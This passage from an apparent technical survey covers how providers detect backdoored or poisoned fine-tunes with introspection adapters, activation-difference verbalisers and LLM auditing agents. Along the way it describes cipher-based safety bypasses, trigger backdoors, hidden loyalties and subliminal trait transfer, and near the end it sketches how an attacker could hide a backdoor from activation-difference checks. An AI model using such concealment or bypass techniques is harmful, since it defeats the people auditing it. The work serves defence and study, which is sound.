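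*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) found the same problem in an outside test on eight fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. The accuracy of the adapter's reports ranged from 100% for some behaviours to 0% for others. Where the adapter failed, more than 95% of its reports confidently described an invented behaviour, and a reviewer would find these reports as fluent as the correct ones.

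Someone auditing a model that is already under suspicion can tolerate some invented descriptions. They have one model and plenty of time to test each description, so a wrong guess wastes only the effort of checking it. AuditBench's scoring fits this situation, since every model has a hidden behaviour and the scoring does not penalise nine wrong guesses out of ten. Inventions can still do harm, however. Honesty steering made models produce false admissions of misalignment, and the agent did worse than with no tool, partly because it wasted its investigation on these false leads.

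Screening is different because nearly all updates are clean. If an adapter falsely reported a harmful behaviour for 5% of clean updates, a provider with 1,000 jobs, one of them malicious, would have to investigate about 50 false alarms to find at most one real attack.

The weight a reviewer should give a claim of sandbagging depends on how likely sandbagging seemed beforehand. The two sandbagging models produce such claims about 2.1 times as often as the others (33.0% against 15.8%). If a reviewer already put the probability of sandbagging at 50%, one claim would raise it to 68%. If only one update in 1,000 came from a sandbagger, the same claim would raise the probability from 0.1% to 0.2%. Asking the same model again adds less evidence than one might expect, because an adapter that wrongly attributes a behaviour to a particular model tends to repeat the error.

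Backdoors make false alarms harder to rule out. If the adapter reports that a model gives dangerous medical advice, a reviewer can check by asking the model medical questions, but a backdoored model will answer properly unless the questions contain the trigger. The adapter usually cannot supply the trigger, so testing may not distinguish a true report of a backdoor from an invented one.

Narrower questions may reduce the problem. In a side experiment, Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter to answer whether a model has one specific behaviour, and it was right more than 90% of the time. A reviewer could use such an adapter to check an initial report. But the test models were like those in its training set, so the result does not show how accurate it would be on unfamiliar ones.

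Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a new adapter for each model under review, using that model's own fine-tuning data. They average the model's activations on up to 500 training examples and subtract the average on ordinary prompts to get a direction v. They then train the adapter to answer general questions about the model's behaviour, with a penalty of max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v)), where h is the model's current activation. This penalty keeps the model's internal state close to its state on the training examples. A second penalty stops the model from acting out the behaviour instead of describing it.

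This method gave some correct reports for all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of invented ones. It takes at most 200 training steps per model and needs no collection of labelled fine-tunes, so it could suit a company that sells fine-tuning and holds the customer's data. But the training prompts begin the model's answer with "Yes" and the start of a statement about what is unusual in its replies. A model that has had an honest update cannot finish that statement truthfully, so the method may still be better suited to auditing than to screening.

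### What a user has to prepare

An introspection adapter works only on fine-tunes of the base model it was trained with, so a provider would need a separate one for each base model it offers, including each new release. Whoever uses the introspection adapter also needs to run the changed model with it attached. A company that sells fine-tuning can do this easily, and so can a federated server that receives each client's LoRA adapter.

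Producing the labelled fine-tunes takes the most resources. Shenoy and colleagues used 598 for the adapter they tested on AuditBench, though they could probably have used fewer. In a version without the DPO stage, an adapter trained on 40% of the behaviours in all eight categories, or about 270 fine-tunes, did just as well on AuditBench. With Qwen3-14B, cutting the number of example questions per fine-tune from 100 to 12 lowered the verbalisation rate by only 6%. Once trained, the adapter can be applied to another update with little more work than asking the model some questions.

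The fine-tunes should vary in how they were made as well as in what they learned. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) shows that, under standard training, these adapters memorise the fine-tunes within about 300 steps. They also perform poorly on models trained with a different learning rate or number of passes over the data. Customers of a fine-tuning service may choose these settings.

Their remedy creates extra examples by averaging the weights of two existing fine-tunes:

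M_new = λM_i + (1 − λ)M_j

with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1. A mixture of a model that mentions tidal pools and one that downplays fire risks tends to do some of both, so the correct answer combines the two descriptions. When three-quarters of the training examples were mixtures, the verbalisation rate on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points without any additional fine-tuning.

Finally, the user needs clean controls, starting with the base model. A behaviour that also appears in the adapter's description of the base model is weak evidence about the update. The other controls should be honest fine-tunes that resemble real customers' jobs in data, size and settings. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) shows the value of close matching. It compared models that differed only in whether they had a hidden behaviour, and two established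 prompting methods, including prefilling, failed to tell them apart.

Adding clean models to the adapter's training set, with "nothing unusual" as the correct answer, might reduce inventions but could also make the adapter miss more attacks. When Shenoy and colleagues included the category of harmless characters in training, the adapter's verbalisation rate on a group of misaligned AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that so many harmless examples taught it not to expect harm. A user who adds clean models to training should keep a large, separate set of clean fine-tunes to measure the false positive rate. Even with no false alarms, it takes about 300 clean models to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

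## Translating activation differences into text

An introspection adapter needs hundreds of labelled fine-tunes before it can describe anything. A reviewer who doesn't have them can instead compare the model's activations before and after the update. The reviewer runs both versions on the same text and, at a chosen layer and token, computes

δ = h_new − h_old

where h_old and h_new are the two versions' activations. Both versions have read the same words, so most of what the activations encode about those words should cancel, which leaves mainly what the update changed. A verbaliser then translates δ into text.

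### The traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves

The difference δ can be informative even when the text is unrelated to what the model learned. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on 10,000 pieces of random web text before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. These averages revealed the subject of the fine-tuning.

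They interpreted the averages with existing tools that need no training. One, Patchscope, inserts δ into a prompt that makes the model repeat its input, and records which tokens then become likely. Another, steering, adds a multiple of δ to the model's activations while it generates text. One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training data that contained only sequences of numbers, so a reviewer reading the data would have found no sign of it. Patchscope put "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" among the ten most likely tokens. When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it produced one about a cat-themed coffee.

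Minder and colleagues call this set of tools the Activation Difference Lens. They gave its output to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to each version of the model. The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models. An agent without the lens's output did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Their explanation is overfitting. If every training example shares a theme, a model can lower its loss by representing that theme whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the component of the new model's activations along δ with the old model's values. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data and, for two of the three models, better on ordinary text.

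If this is right, the trace should fade when the training data are more varied, and it did. Adding one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened it substantially. With equal amounts of unrelated and fine-tuning documents, no agent averaged more than 2 on a five-point scale. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

### Activation oracles and autoencoders

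Patchscope produces single words. Two newer tools produce sentences.

An activation oracle is a copy of the model that researchers fine-tune to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the question and add a supplied vector v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, scaled to the same size:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

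The oracle trains on about a million examples whose answers follow from the text that produced the activations. Some examples cover the instructions the model was following, others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive, and the rest require the oracle to predict nearby words. None of the examples involve fine-tuned models. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 GPU-hours for one with 70 billion.

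A natural language autoencoder needs no questions or answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together at Anthropic. A verbaliser writes a description of an activation, and a reconstructor, which sees only the description, tries to rebuild the activation from it. The verbaliser earns a higher reward when the rebuilt vector is closer to the original. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, write the reward as

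r = −(1/d) ‖N(h) − N(ĥ)‖² = −2(1 − cos(h, ĥ))

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation, d is its number of entries, and N rescales a vector to length √d. The reward is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, −2 if the vectors are at right angles and −4 if they point in opposite directions.

This reward does not require a description to be readable or true. In early experiments, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now first train both models on readable summaries written by Claude. They measure reconstruction quality by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation. Their autoencoders for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, not counting the training on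 summaries.

### A worked reading

Suppose an activation has three entries. For the same token, the old model gives (2, 1, 2) and the new one gives (2, 1.3, 2.4), so the difference δ is (0, 0.3, 0.4). The verbaliser describes δ, and the reconstructor turns the description into a vector that points along (0, 0.4, 0.3). The cosine between this vector and δ is 0.24/0.25 = 0.96, and the reward is −0.08.

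The verbaliser receives δ only after rescaling. A δ a thousandth as large in the same direction would produce the same input, so a reader can't tell from the description how much the model changed. Activation oracles have the same limitation because they divide v by its length. A reviewer should therefore record the size of δ separately, because the verbaliser may describe a trivial difference as confidently as a serious one.

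Blasi Núñez and colleagues give an example from a version of Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. One description of the difference reads, in part, "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure, listing unconventional investing". The opening words about format recur in nearly all of the autoencoder's descriptions, whatever the fine-tuning, so a reviewer can ignore them. The rest concerns finance, and "unconventional" is a faint hint that something may be wrong. The description does not establish that the advice is harmful, but it gives the reviewer a reason to ask the new model how to invest some savings.

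### Secret words

Blasi Núñez and colleagues' main test used models fine-tuned to play a guessing game, in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. For each of Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, they had 20 fine-tunes, each with a different word. The autoencoders came from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who had trained them only on single activations of the original models.

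The researchers first checked whether an autoencoder can interpret the result of adding and subtracting activations, using word analogies such as king − man + woman, which should give "queen". With activations taken at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the right answer, and the descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

They then checked whether an autoencoder still works on a fine-tuned version of its model. The table gives the average change in the fraction of variance explained:

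| Model | Neutral text | Prompts demanding the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.08 | −0.31 |

Only the autoencoder for Llama, the largest model, lost much accuracy. Fine-tuning had moved Llama's activations furthest, and its autoencoder also lost more accuracy for each unit of movement. It was more accurate to begin with, so it remained about as good as Qwen's. But a large enough update can make an autoencoder useless, as happened with Qwen2.5-Coder after its developers trained it on another 5.5 trillion tokens.

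In the main test, the researchers ran both versions of each model on 20 neutral prompts, such as a request for rainy-day activities. The autoencoder generated four descriptions of the activation difference at each token, and the researchers counted a success if any of the four contained the secret word. The descriptions contained the word for most of the fine-tunes.

Success rates were highest before the user's message, in the system prompt ("You are a helpful assistant") and the markers that separate the parts of a chat. A language model's activation at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the difference at these positions is the same whatever the user writes. A reviewer can measure it once, without thinking up prompts or having the new model write anything. For a given fine-tune, success at any one of these positions tended to be all or nothing, but a word missing at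 one position usually appeared at another. Within the user's message, success rates were lower, mostly below 30%, but more even.

The scoring makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers knew which word to look for. A reviewer would have to pick that word out from the others in dozens of descriptions. Some words also appear regardless of the fine-tuning. For Qwen, "book" appeared in 40% of the readings for models with a different secret, so the autoencoder's success on the model whose secret was "book" is not evidence that it detected the secret.

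Karvonen and colleagues ran a stricter test on a similar set of 20 models based on Gemma 2 9B. They asked an activation oracle for the secret word. It was right 21% of the time, against 4% for the best of the older tools for inspecting a model's internals. The oracle was given the new model's activations rather than the difference, which may have made its task harder.

Further training can improve an autoencoder. Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued training on word analogies and six of the secret-word models, adding 1 to the reward whenever a description contained the right word. On seven models with other secrets, the share of readings that named the word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B. All of these models played the same game, so it is unclear whether the training would help with any other kind of update.

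### Bad advice

The second test is closer to what a reviewer would face. Emergent misalignment is a tendency of models to become broadly harmful after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving dangerous medical advice. An agent received readings of three Qwen2.5 7B fine-tunes of this kind and had to work out what each had learned. A second language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. For a grade of 2, the agent must identify either the subject or that the advice is bad, and higher grades require both.

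| Fine-tuned on | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | Autoencoder | Five prompts, no readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The autoencoder beat the agent that could only chat with the models, but that agent was a weak baseline because it had only five prompts. The lens, which needs no training, did best on average. Blasi Núñez and colleagues say the autoencoder scored lower partly because its descriptions tended to open with remarks about format, which the agent reading them mistook for the main finding.

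All of these scores may be too optimistic. Karvonen and colleagues gave the same kind of test to models whose fine-tuning data were half ordinary chat. The lens and the oracle both averaged about 2, a score that means identifying the subject of the fine-tuning but not that anything was wrong with it. However, the base models were different, and outside their narrow subject most of these fine-tuned models behaved well, so there was also less to find.

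### Whether the description comes from the model

A verbaliser is itself a language model, so it could produce a plausible description using only what can be inferred from the input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested a forerunner of activation oracles on questions such as which currency a country uses. A Llama model answered 64% correctly whether it was given the activations or only the text that had produced them. A Ministral model answered 61% correctly with the activations and 68% with only the text.

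They then taught a model invented facts about invented people, so that the answers existed only in that model. The verbaliser scored zero on all six kinds of fact. In the reverse experiment, they taught the facts to the verbaliser instead of the model under study. The verbaliser then answered correctly between 12% and 45% of the time. The activations could not have contained these answers, so it was answering from its own memory or guessing.

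Karvonen and colleagues responded with a similar test in which the invented people had real foods and sports as favourites. Given activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, their oracles named the right favourite about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles had never seen these facts, so they were getting some information from the activations, but most of their answers were wrong.

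Subtracting activations answers part of the objection. Both versions of a secret-word model read the same neutral prompt, which doesn't contain the word, so a verbaliser cannot find the word by reconstructing the input. The verbaliser may still be drawing on its own knowledge, which would explain why "book" keeps appearing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that backdoor triggers may be as hard to recover from activations as through self-description.

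Even a description that draws on the activations can contain made-up claims. Given a text about Korean history, an autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more often true. A good reconstruction score is weak evidence for any single claim, though *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that it is the main test users apply. Deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average.

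Researchers disagree about whether more training produces more false claims. In the Claude autoencoders, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported details increased during training on three families of open models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. They report that a reward based on distinguishing distributions of activations, instead of reconstructing a single activation, keeps most of the benefit and limits the unsupported details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also reduced false claims, and found that long training can lower scores on some auditing tasks.

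Oracles have similar faults. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) describe answers that are false or too vague to check. They suspect that the usual training data encourage guessing because they include questions whose answers may not be in the activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to sample several answers and keep only those that agree. This cannot help if the oracle consistently misses the concept in question.

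### Whether the test models were too easy

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined how much success depends on how researchers build their test models. They trained 61 small models, each to have one of three quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusting each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

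They also made 96 distilled models. In distillation, a clean model learns from the answers of another model, in this case one that already had the quirk. An agent then read an activation oracle's answers about unrelated prompts and tried to identify the quirk:

| How the model acquired its quirk | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average | 41.1% |
| Direct training, with the quirk mixed into a full round of preference training | 10.8% |
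| Distillation, average | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a model trained on example chats | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a model given extra preference training | 6.0% |

These differences make detection rates very hard to predict. The models had only about a billion weights and their quirks were harmless, but detection varied almost sevenfold even though nobody was trying to hide anything. A customer who uploads answers written by an already poisoned model would be distilling that model, perhaps without knowing that this makes the result harder to detect.

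Diluting the data had a less consistent effect than Minder and colleagues found. Across eight comparisons with equal amounts of quirk-related and unrelated data, dilution substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The amount of unrelated text in a dataset is therefore a poor predictor of whether the method will work.

Both oracles and simpler tools generally did better with activation differences than with the new model's activations alone. Szablewski and colleagues caution that auditors of a finished commercial model often have no earlier version to compare it with, but someone deciding whether to accept an update always has one and can therefore compute the differences.

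Autoencoder descriptions have also helped explain a fault that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, well before it wrote any Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples, and then found examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had been left in the original language. They were investigating a known symptom, though, which a reviewer screening an update usually doesn't have.

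### When to use it

The Activation Difference Lens is a sensible first check because it needs no trained verbaliser and works on any model whose activations the reviewer can record, though finding the right steering strength can require about 100 trial runs. An activation oracle is worth training when the reviewer has specific questions or expects many updates to the same base model. An autoencoder takes far more computation and did worse on bad advice, but its descriptions can include possibilities that nobody thought to ask about.

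Self-description beat an activation oracle on AuditBench, and it is the better choice for someone who has a large set of labelled fine-tunes and expects attacks like those in the set. Activation differences are more useful for a newly released base model or a kind of change that no labelled fine-tune covers.

The two methods can also find different things. The introspection adapter never revealed the hidden aim of the model trained to seek high scores from its reward model. Agents equipped with an autoencoder discovered the same kind of aim in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 without seeing the training data. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained that autoencoder from the suspect model, which would take too much compute to repeat for every update. The choice of layer also mattered, since an autoencoder trained on a later layer revealed individual habits but not the aim.

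Reading one update takes little compute by comparison. Four descriptions at each of ten positions, at about 500 tokens each, total 20,000 tokens. As with an introspection adapter, the reviewer needs readings of honest fine-tunes as a baseline. Every secret-word and bad-advice model in these tests had a trained-in behavior to find, so the results don't include a false positive rate.

Nobody in these studies tried to read a single gradient step. The trace seems to come from many examples that share a theme, and Minder and colleagues found that it weakened when they used fewer examples. One step on a large mixed batch should leave very little trace, possibly no more than rounding error, but the verbaliser would still describe it fluently after rescaling. Comparing checkpoints that are further apart in training is more promising. When Minder and colleagues compared a model before chat training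 with a version that had been through both chat training and narrow fine-tuning, their agent identified the fine-tuning about as well as before.

Deliberate concealment is also untested. The secret-word models had learned not to say their word, but nobody had trained them to keep it out of their activations. An attacker who submits weights directly could train the new model to behave harmfully on triggered text while penalising any difference from the old model's activations on ordinary text. The activation difference at the tokens before the user's message might then be close to zero, and a reviewer would learn nothing from it unless the test prompts contained the trigger.

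## Auditing a fine-tuning job with a language model agent

A company that sells fine-tuning can often work out which prompts might reveal a backdoor, because it holds the customer's data. If the customer taught the model a trigger or a cipher, the data usually contains examples of it. Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent from a language model that can call tools. The agent reads the data to guess what an attacker might want, then tests the guess on the fine-tuned model.

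### How an audit works

In the main experiments, the agent was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It had the dataset, access to the model before and after fine-tuning, and instructions that didn't mention any particular attack. It could use its tools in any order, but a thorough audit goes roughly like this:

1. The agent views training examples one at a time.
2. It requests a summary of the whole dataset. A smaller model reads the examples in batches of 100 and copies out any that look suspicious, and a further call condenses the results.
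3. It forms a hypothesis, such as that a certain string at the start of a message switches off the model's refusals.
4. It sends the same prompts to both versions of the model and compares the answers. It can write Python code to encode prompts or decode replies.
5. It runs HEx-PHI, a benchmark of about 300 harmful requests, adapted to the hypothesis. For example, it can insert the suspected trigger into every request. Another language model judges how many of the answers are harmful.
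6. It gives a risk score from 0 to 10 and explains its evidence. Scores of 9 and 10 are for severe and systematic safety failures.

One of the attacks taught GPT-4.1 a cipher. The agent worked out the cipher after viewing three examples and used it to write a harmful request. The original model replied that the message looked scrambled, but the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an earlier attack of this kind on GPT-4 got past four defences: data screening, added safety examples, tests after training and filters on the model's output. Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter could report that such models had stopped refusing, but only an auditor that knows the cipher can confirm the report.

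### What each tool contributes

The test set had eight attacks and five honest fine-tuning jobs, all on OpenAI models. Egler and colleagues audited each job 20 times with every set of tools:

| Tools | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 5% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question both models | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| View data | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
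| View data, question models | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| The same, plus standard benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| The same, plus data summaries instead | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| The same, plus adapted benchmark instead | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| View data, question models, adapted benchmark, summaries | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of these, plus running code | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Questioning the models is almost useless without the data, because the agent doesn't know what to ask about. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a method that compares a model's outputs before and after fine-tuning on a fixed list of tasks. When the poisoned task was not on the list, the method missed most of the poisoned models.

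The standard benchmark also misses attacks that work only under certain conditions. The agent's reports on individual audits show how much the adapted version can reveal:

| What the customer trained the model to do | Harmful answers, ordinary prompts | Harmful answers, suspected attack applied |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt an obedient persona | 10.0% | 84.0% |
| The same, with the malicious examples hidden among 99 times as many harmless ones | 2.3% | 51.0% |
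| Seem to refuse, then comply | 0.7% | 31.3% |
| Write insecure code after a trigger | 6.3% | 40.3% |
| Answer in a cipher that looks like poetry | 14.3% | 34.7% |

By comparison, a model trained on Alpaca, a harmless set of instructions and answers, gave harmful answers to 7.3% of ordinary prompts. Three of the five attacks therefore looked safer than this benign job until the agent applied its hypothesis.

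The detection rate fell slightly when the agent had tools to question the models as well as view the data. Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar pattern on AuditBench, where tools that produced accurate evidence when used on their own often did not improve the agent's performance. The agent might underuse a tool, fail to separate the evidence from noise, or draw the wrong conclusion from it.

At a 5% false positive rate, the tool set in the second-to-last row of the tool table does almost as well as the full set. A few honest jobs with very high scores could account for the difference between the two sets at 1%, so the 4.2% in that row probably doesn't mean that its tools work badly together. For the same reason, the ability to run code is probably worth much less than the 52 percentage points it appears to add.

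### Why the best detector has a lower AUROC

The agent has a lower AUROC with the full set of tools than with the set that includes the adapted benchmark but no summaries or code, because AUROC also counts the attacks that the agent failed to recognise.

With all tools, 56% of the attack audits scored at least 9, and only one honest audit did. These high-scoring attack audits contribute about 0.56 to the AUROC of 0.811, so the other 44% contribute only 0.25. That 44% therefore outscored honest audits about 57% of the time (0.25/0.44), little better than chance. The same calculation for the smaller set of tools gives about 75%.

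The extra tools gave the agent more ways to find fault with honest jobs, which raised the scores of some of these jobs into the same range as attacks it had not understood. This hardly affects an operator who acts only on scores of 9 or more, but it would affect one who wanted to rank all jobs by risk and have people review the riskiest first.

### Having a second agent review ten audits

Audits of the same job can produce different results, partly because an agent may focus too much on the few examples it happened to view. Egler and colleagues therefore ran ten audits of a job and gave the results to another agent, which could read the full transcripts and investigate further before giving the final score. Using only tools for viewing data and questioning models, this method caught 49.4% of attacks with no false positives. A single audit with the same tools caught 5.6%.

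The advantage is smaller at a 5% false positive rate, where the figures are 55.8% and 40.4%. A single audit with these tools cost about $1, so ten audits and a review would cost at least $11. That is affordable for the fine-tuning jobs in the experiment, which cost $120 on average, but some attacks cost much less. Egler and colleagues didn't report whether averaging the ten scores would have worked as well.

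### Which attacks the agent caught

With all tools and a threshold of 9, the agent detected every attack at least once. It often also explained the attack correctly, which gives a human reviewer something to check.

Attacks with a visible pattern were the easiest to detect. In the two attacks based on system prompts, no single example is harmful, but the same unusual instructions recur throughout the data. The agent could copy those instructions into the benchmark and test whether they triggered harmful answers. The insecure-code backdoor received some of the highest scores. Egler and colleagues suspect that this is partly because Claude's training data discussed "sleeper agents", models with hidden backdoors. The agent might not have this advantage with less well-known attacks.

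Hiding the malicious examples made a large difference when the agent could only view the data. If 10 of 1,000 examples are malicious, an agent that views 20 at random has an 18% chance of seeing at least one. Summaries of the full dataset solved this problem.

The poetry cipher was harder than the simple substitution cipher because the agent had to keep track of a message spread over a long text. The detection rate was lowest for subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data.

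### Honest jobs that look dangerous

The agent also often gave benign jobs high scores, sometimes with good reason. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text occasionally tried to answer harmful requests in Kashmiri that it should have refused. Its answers were mostly gibberish, and the agent gave it a 4 in one audit. A model fine-tuned to link proteins to diseases answered weapons questions that the original model had refused, when the questions resembled its training data. The agent gave it a 6 in one audit.

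In other cases, the agent's attacks may have been too aggressive. It got the Alpaca model to comply with an encoded request for ways to destroy property, but the answer only listed generic offences such as vandalism and arson. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can jailbreak a harmless model, so an auditor that is better at attacking models is not necessarily better at classifying them.

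Honest fine-tuning can also weaken safety much more than this. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to stop refusing safe requests that sound dangerous. The training reduced needless refusals from 8.8% to 0.4%, as a legitimate customer would want, but it also raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 11.3% to 87.3%.

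If the customer was honest, flagging this job counts as a false positive, but the provider would still not want to deploy the model. A single risk score does not distinguish a malicious customer from a dangerous model. Separate scores would let a provider block the model without accusing the customer.

### Newer auditors and other poisoned datasets

The choice of auditor affects how many attacks the agent catches. When the agent could only view data and question models, Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, caught 20.3% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, while OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6%. Egler and colleagues did not use the more capable Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to work with ciphers and some weapons-related content. A provider would need an auditor without those restrictions.

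Yoon and colleagues gave five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, only the training data from several attacks. All five flagged the obedient persona every time, and their detection rates were 98% to 100% for the attack that seems to refuse and then complies. This suggests that newer models are better at recognising these patterns, but Yoon and colleagues do not report how often the same models flagged honest datasets.

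Of the newer models, four never flagged a small dataset that weakens safety while looking like an ordinary attempt to reduce needless refusals, and Opus 4.7 flagged it 8% of the time. Reading the data more carefully may not help, since an honest customer could upload the same data. However, models trained on it answered 55% to 82% of harmful requests with no trigger or special prompt, so the standard benchmark would have revealed the problem. The fine-tuning jobs cost between $0.10 and $1.70, so even a $1 audit could cost more than the job it checks.

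For some other attacks, an auditor can learn more from the training data than from the model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme actions that favour one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger this behaviour. Five standard questioning techniques never revealed the loyalty unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about, and even then they succeeded at most 17% of the time.

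Lamerton and Roger also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random training conversations from each dataset for how concerning they were:

| Share of data poisoned | Conversations given the top rating | Of those, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

They argue that one flagged conversation is enough to trigger an investigation. But about two harmless conversations per 100 also received the top rating, so an unpoisoned dataset of this kind would also trigger an investigation. The rating is useful for choosing which examples to investigate, but not for deciding whether a dataset is poisoned.

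Human help may improve an audit. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The test was small, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

### Subliminal learning

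Reading the data is least useful when the harm is not in its meaning. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a "teacher" model that liked owls write sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on them came to prefer owls too. The same method can pass on broadly harmful behaviour. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) finds that students imitate their teachers' individual activations rather than any broader meaning, which helps explain why a reader can notice so little in the text.

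Egler and colleagues included a job of this kind, which used numbers generated by a misaligned teacher. In one audit, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 4.3% of the benchmark's requests, compared with 5.3% for the original model. The agent still scored the job 6, partly because of harmful answers that the original model also gave. When the agent flagged the job, it often did so because it suspected that the request to reply with "just the numbers" was a jailbreak. That suspicion was close to the truth, since similar wording helps bring out the misalignment, but the agent had not discovered how the trait got into the data.

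Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA training. But in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) made the effect stronger by training only the embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into vectors. A provider therefore shouldn't assume that avoiding LoRA prevents subliminal learning.

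Hu, Koyejo and Potts also developed a way to find the hidden trait, called SALVE. It assumes that the teacher had a secret system prompt, such as an instruction to love cats, and looks for the prompt s that makes the original model most likely to produce the dataset:

minimise over s: −average of log P(y | x, s)

Here x is a request in the dataset and y is the teacher's response. SALVE first finds a soft prompt that minimises this loss, then asks the model to describe that prompt in words. It builds the description one sentence at a time, keeping the sentences that best predict the data. The average loss was 0.523 with no prompt, 0.410 with the true prompt and 0.437 with SALVE's description.

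SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, so the information was in the data. GPT-5.4-mini never identified it, even though it read examples from the data and proposed prompts over many rounds. SALVE also recovered traits from datasets that did not pass them on to the student, so its output is a reason to test the student but doesn't prove that the student changed. All 20 runs used data with a hidden trait, so they don't measure false positives.

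Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for the trait in the weight differences instead. Their method, STIFLE, fine-tunes the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher. The trait should change the weights by about the same amount each time, while the skills that each dataset teaches should vary. If Δ̄ is the average weight difference and S is the covariance matrix of the differences, the estimated direction of the trait is

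û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

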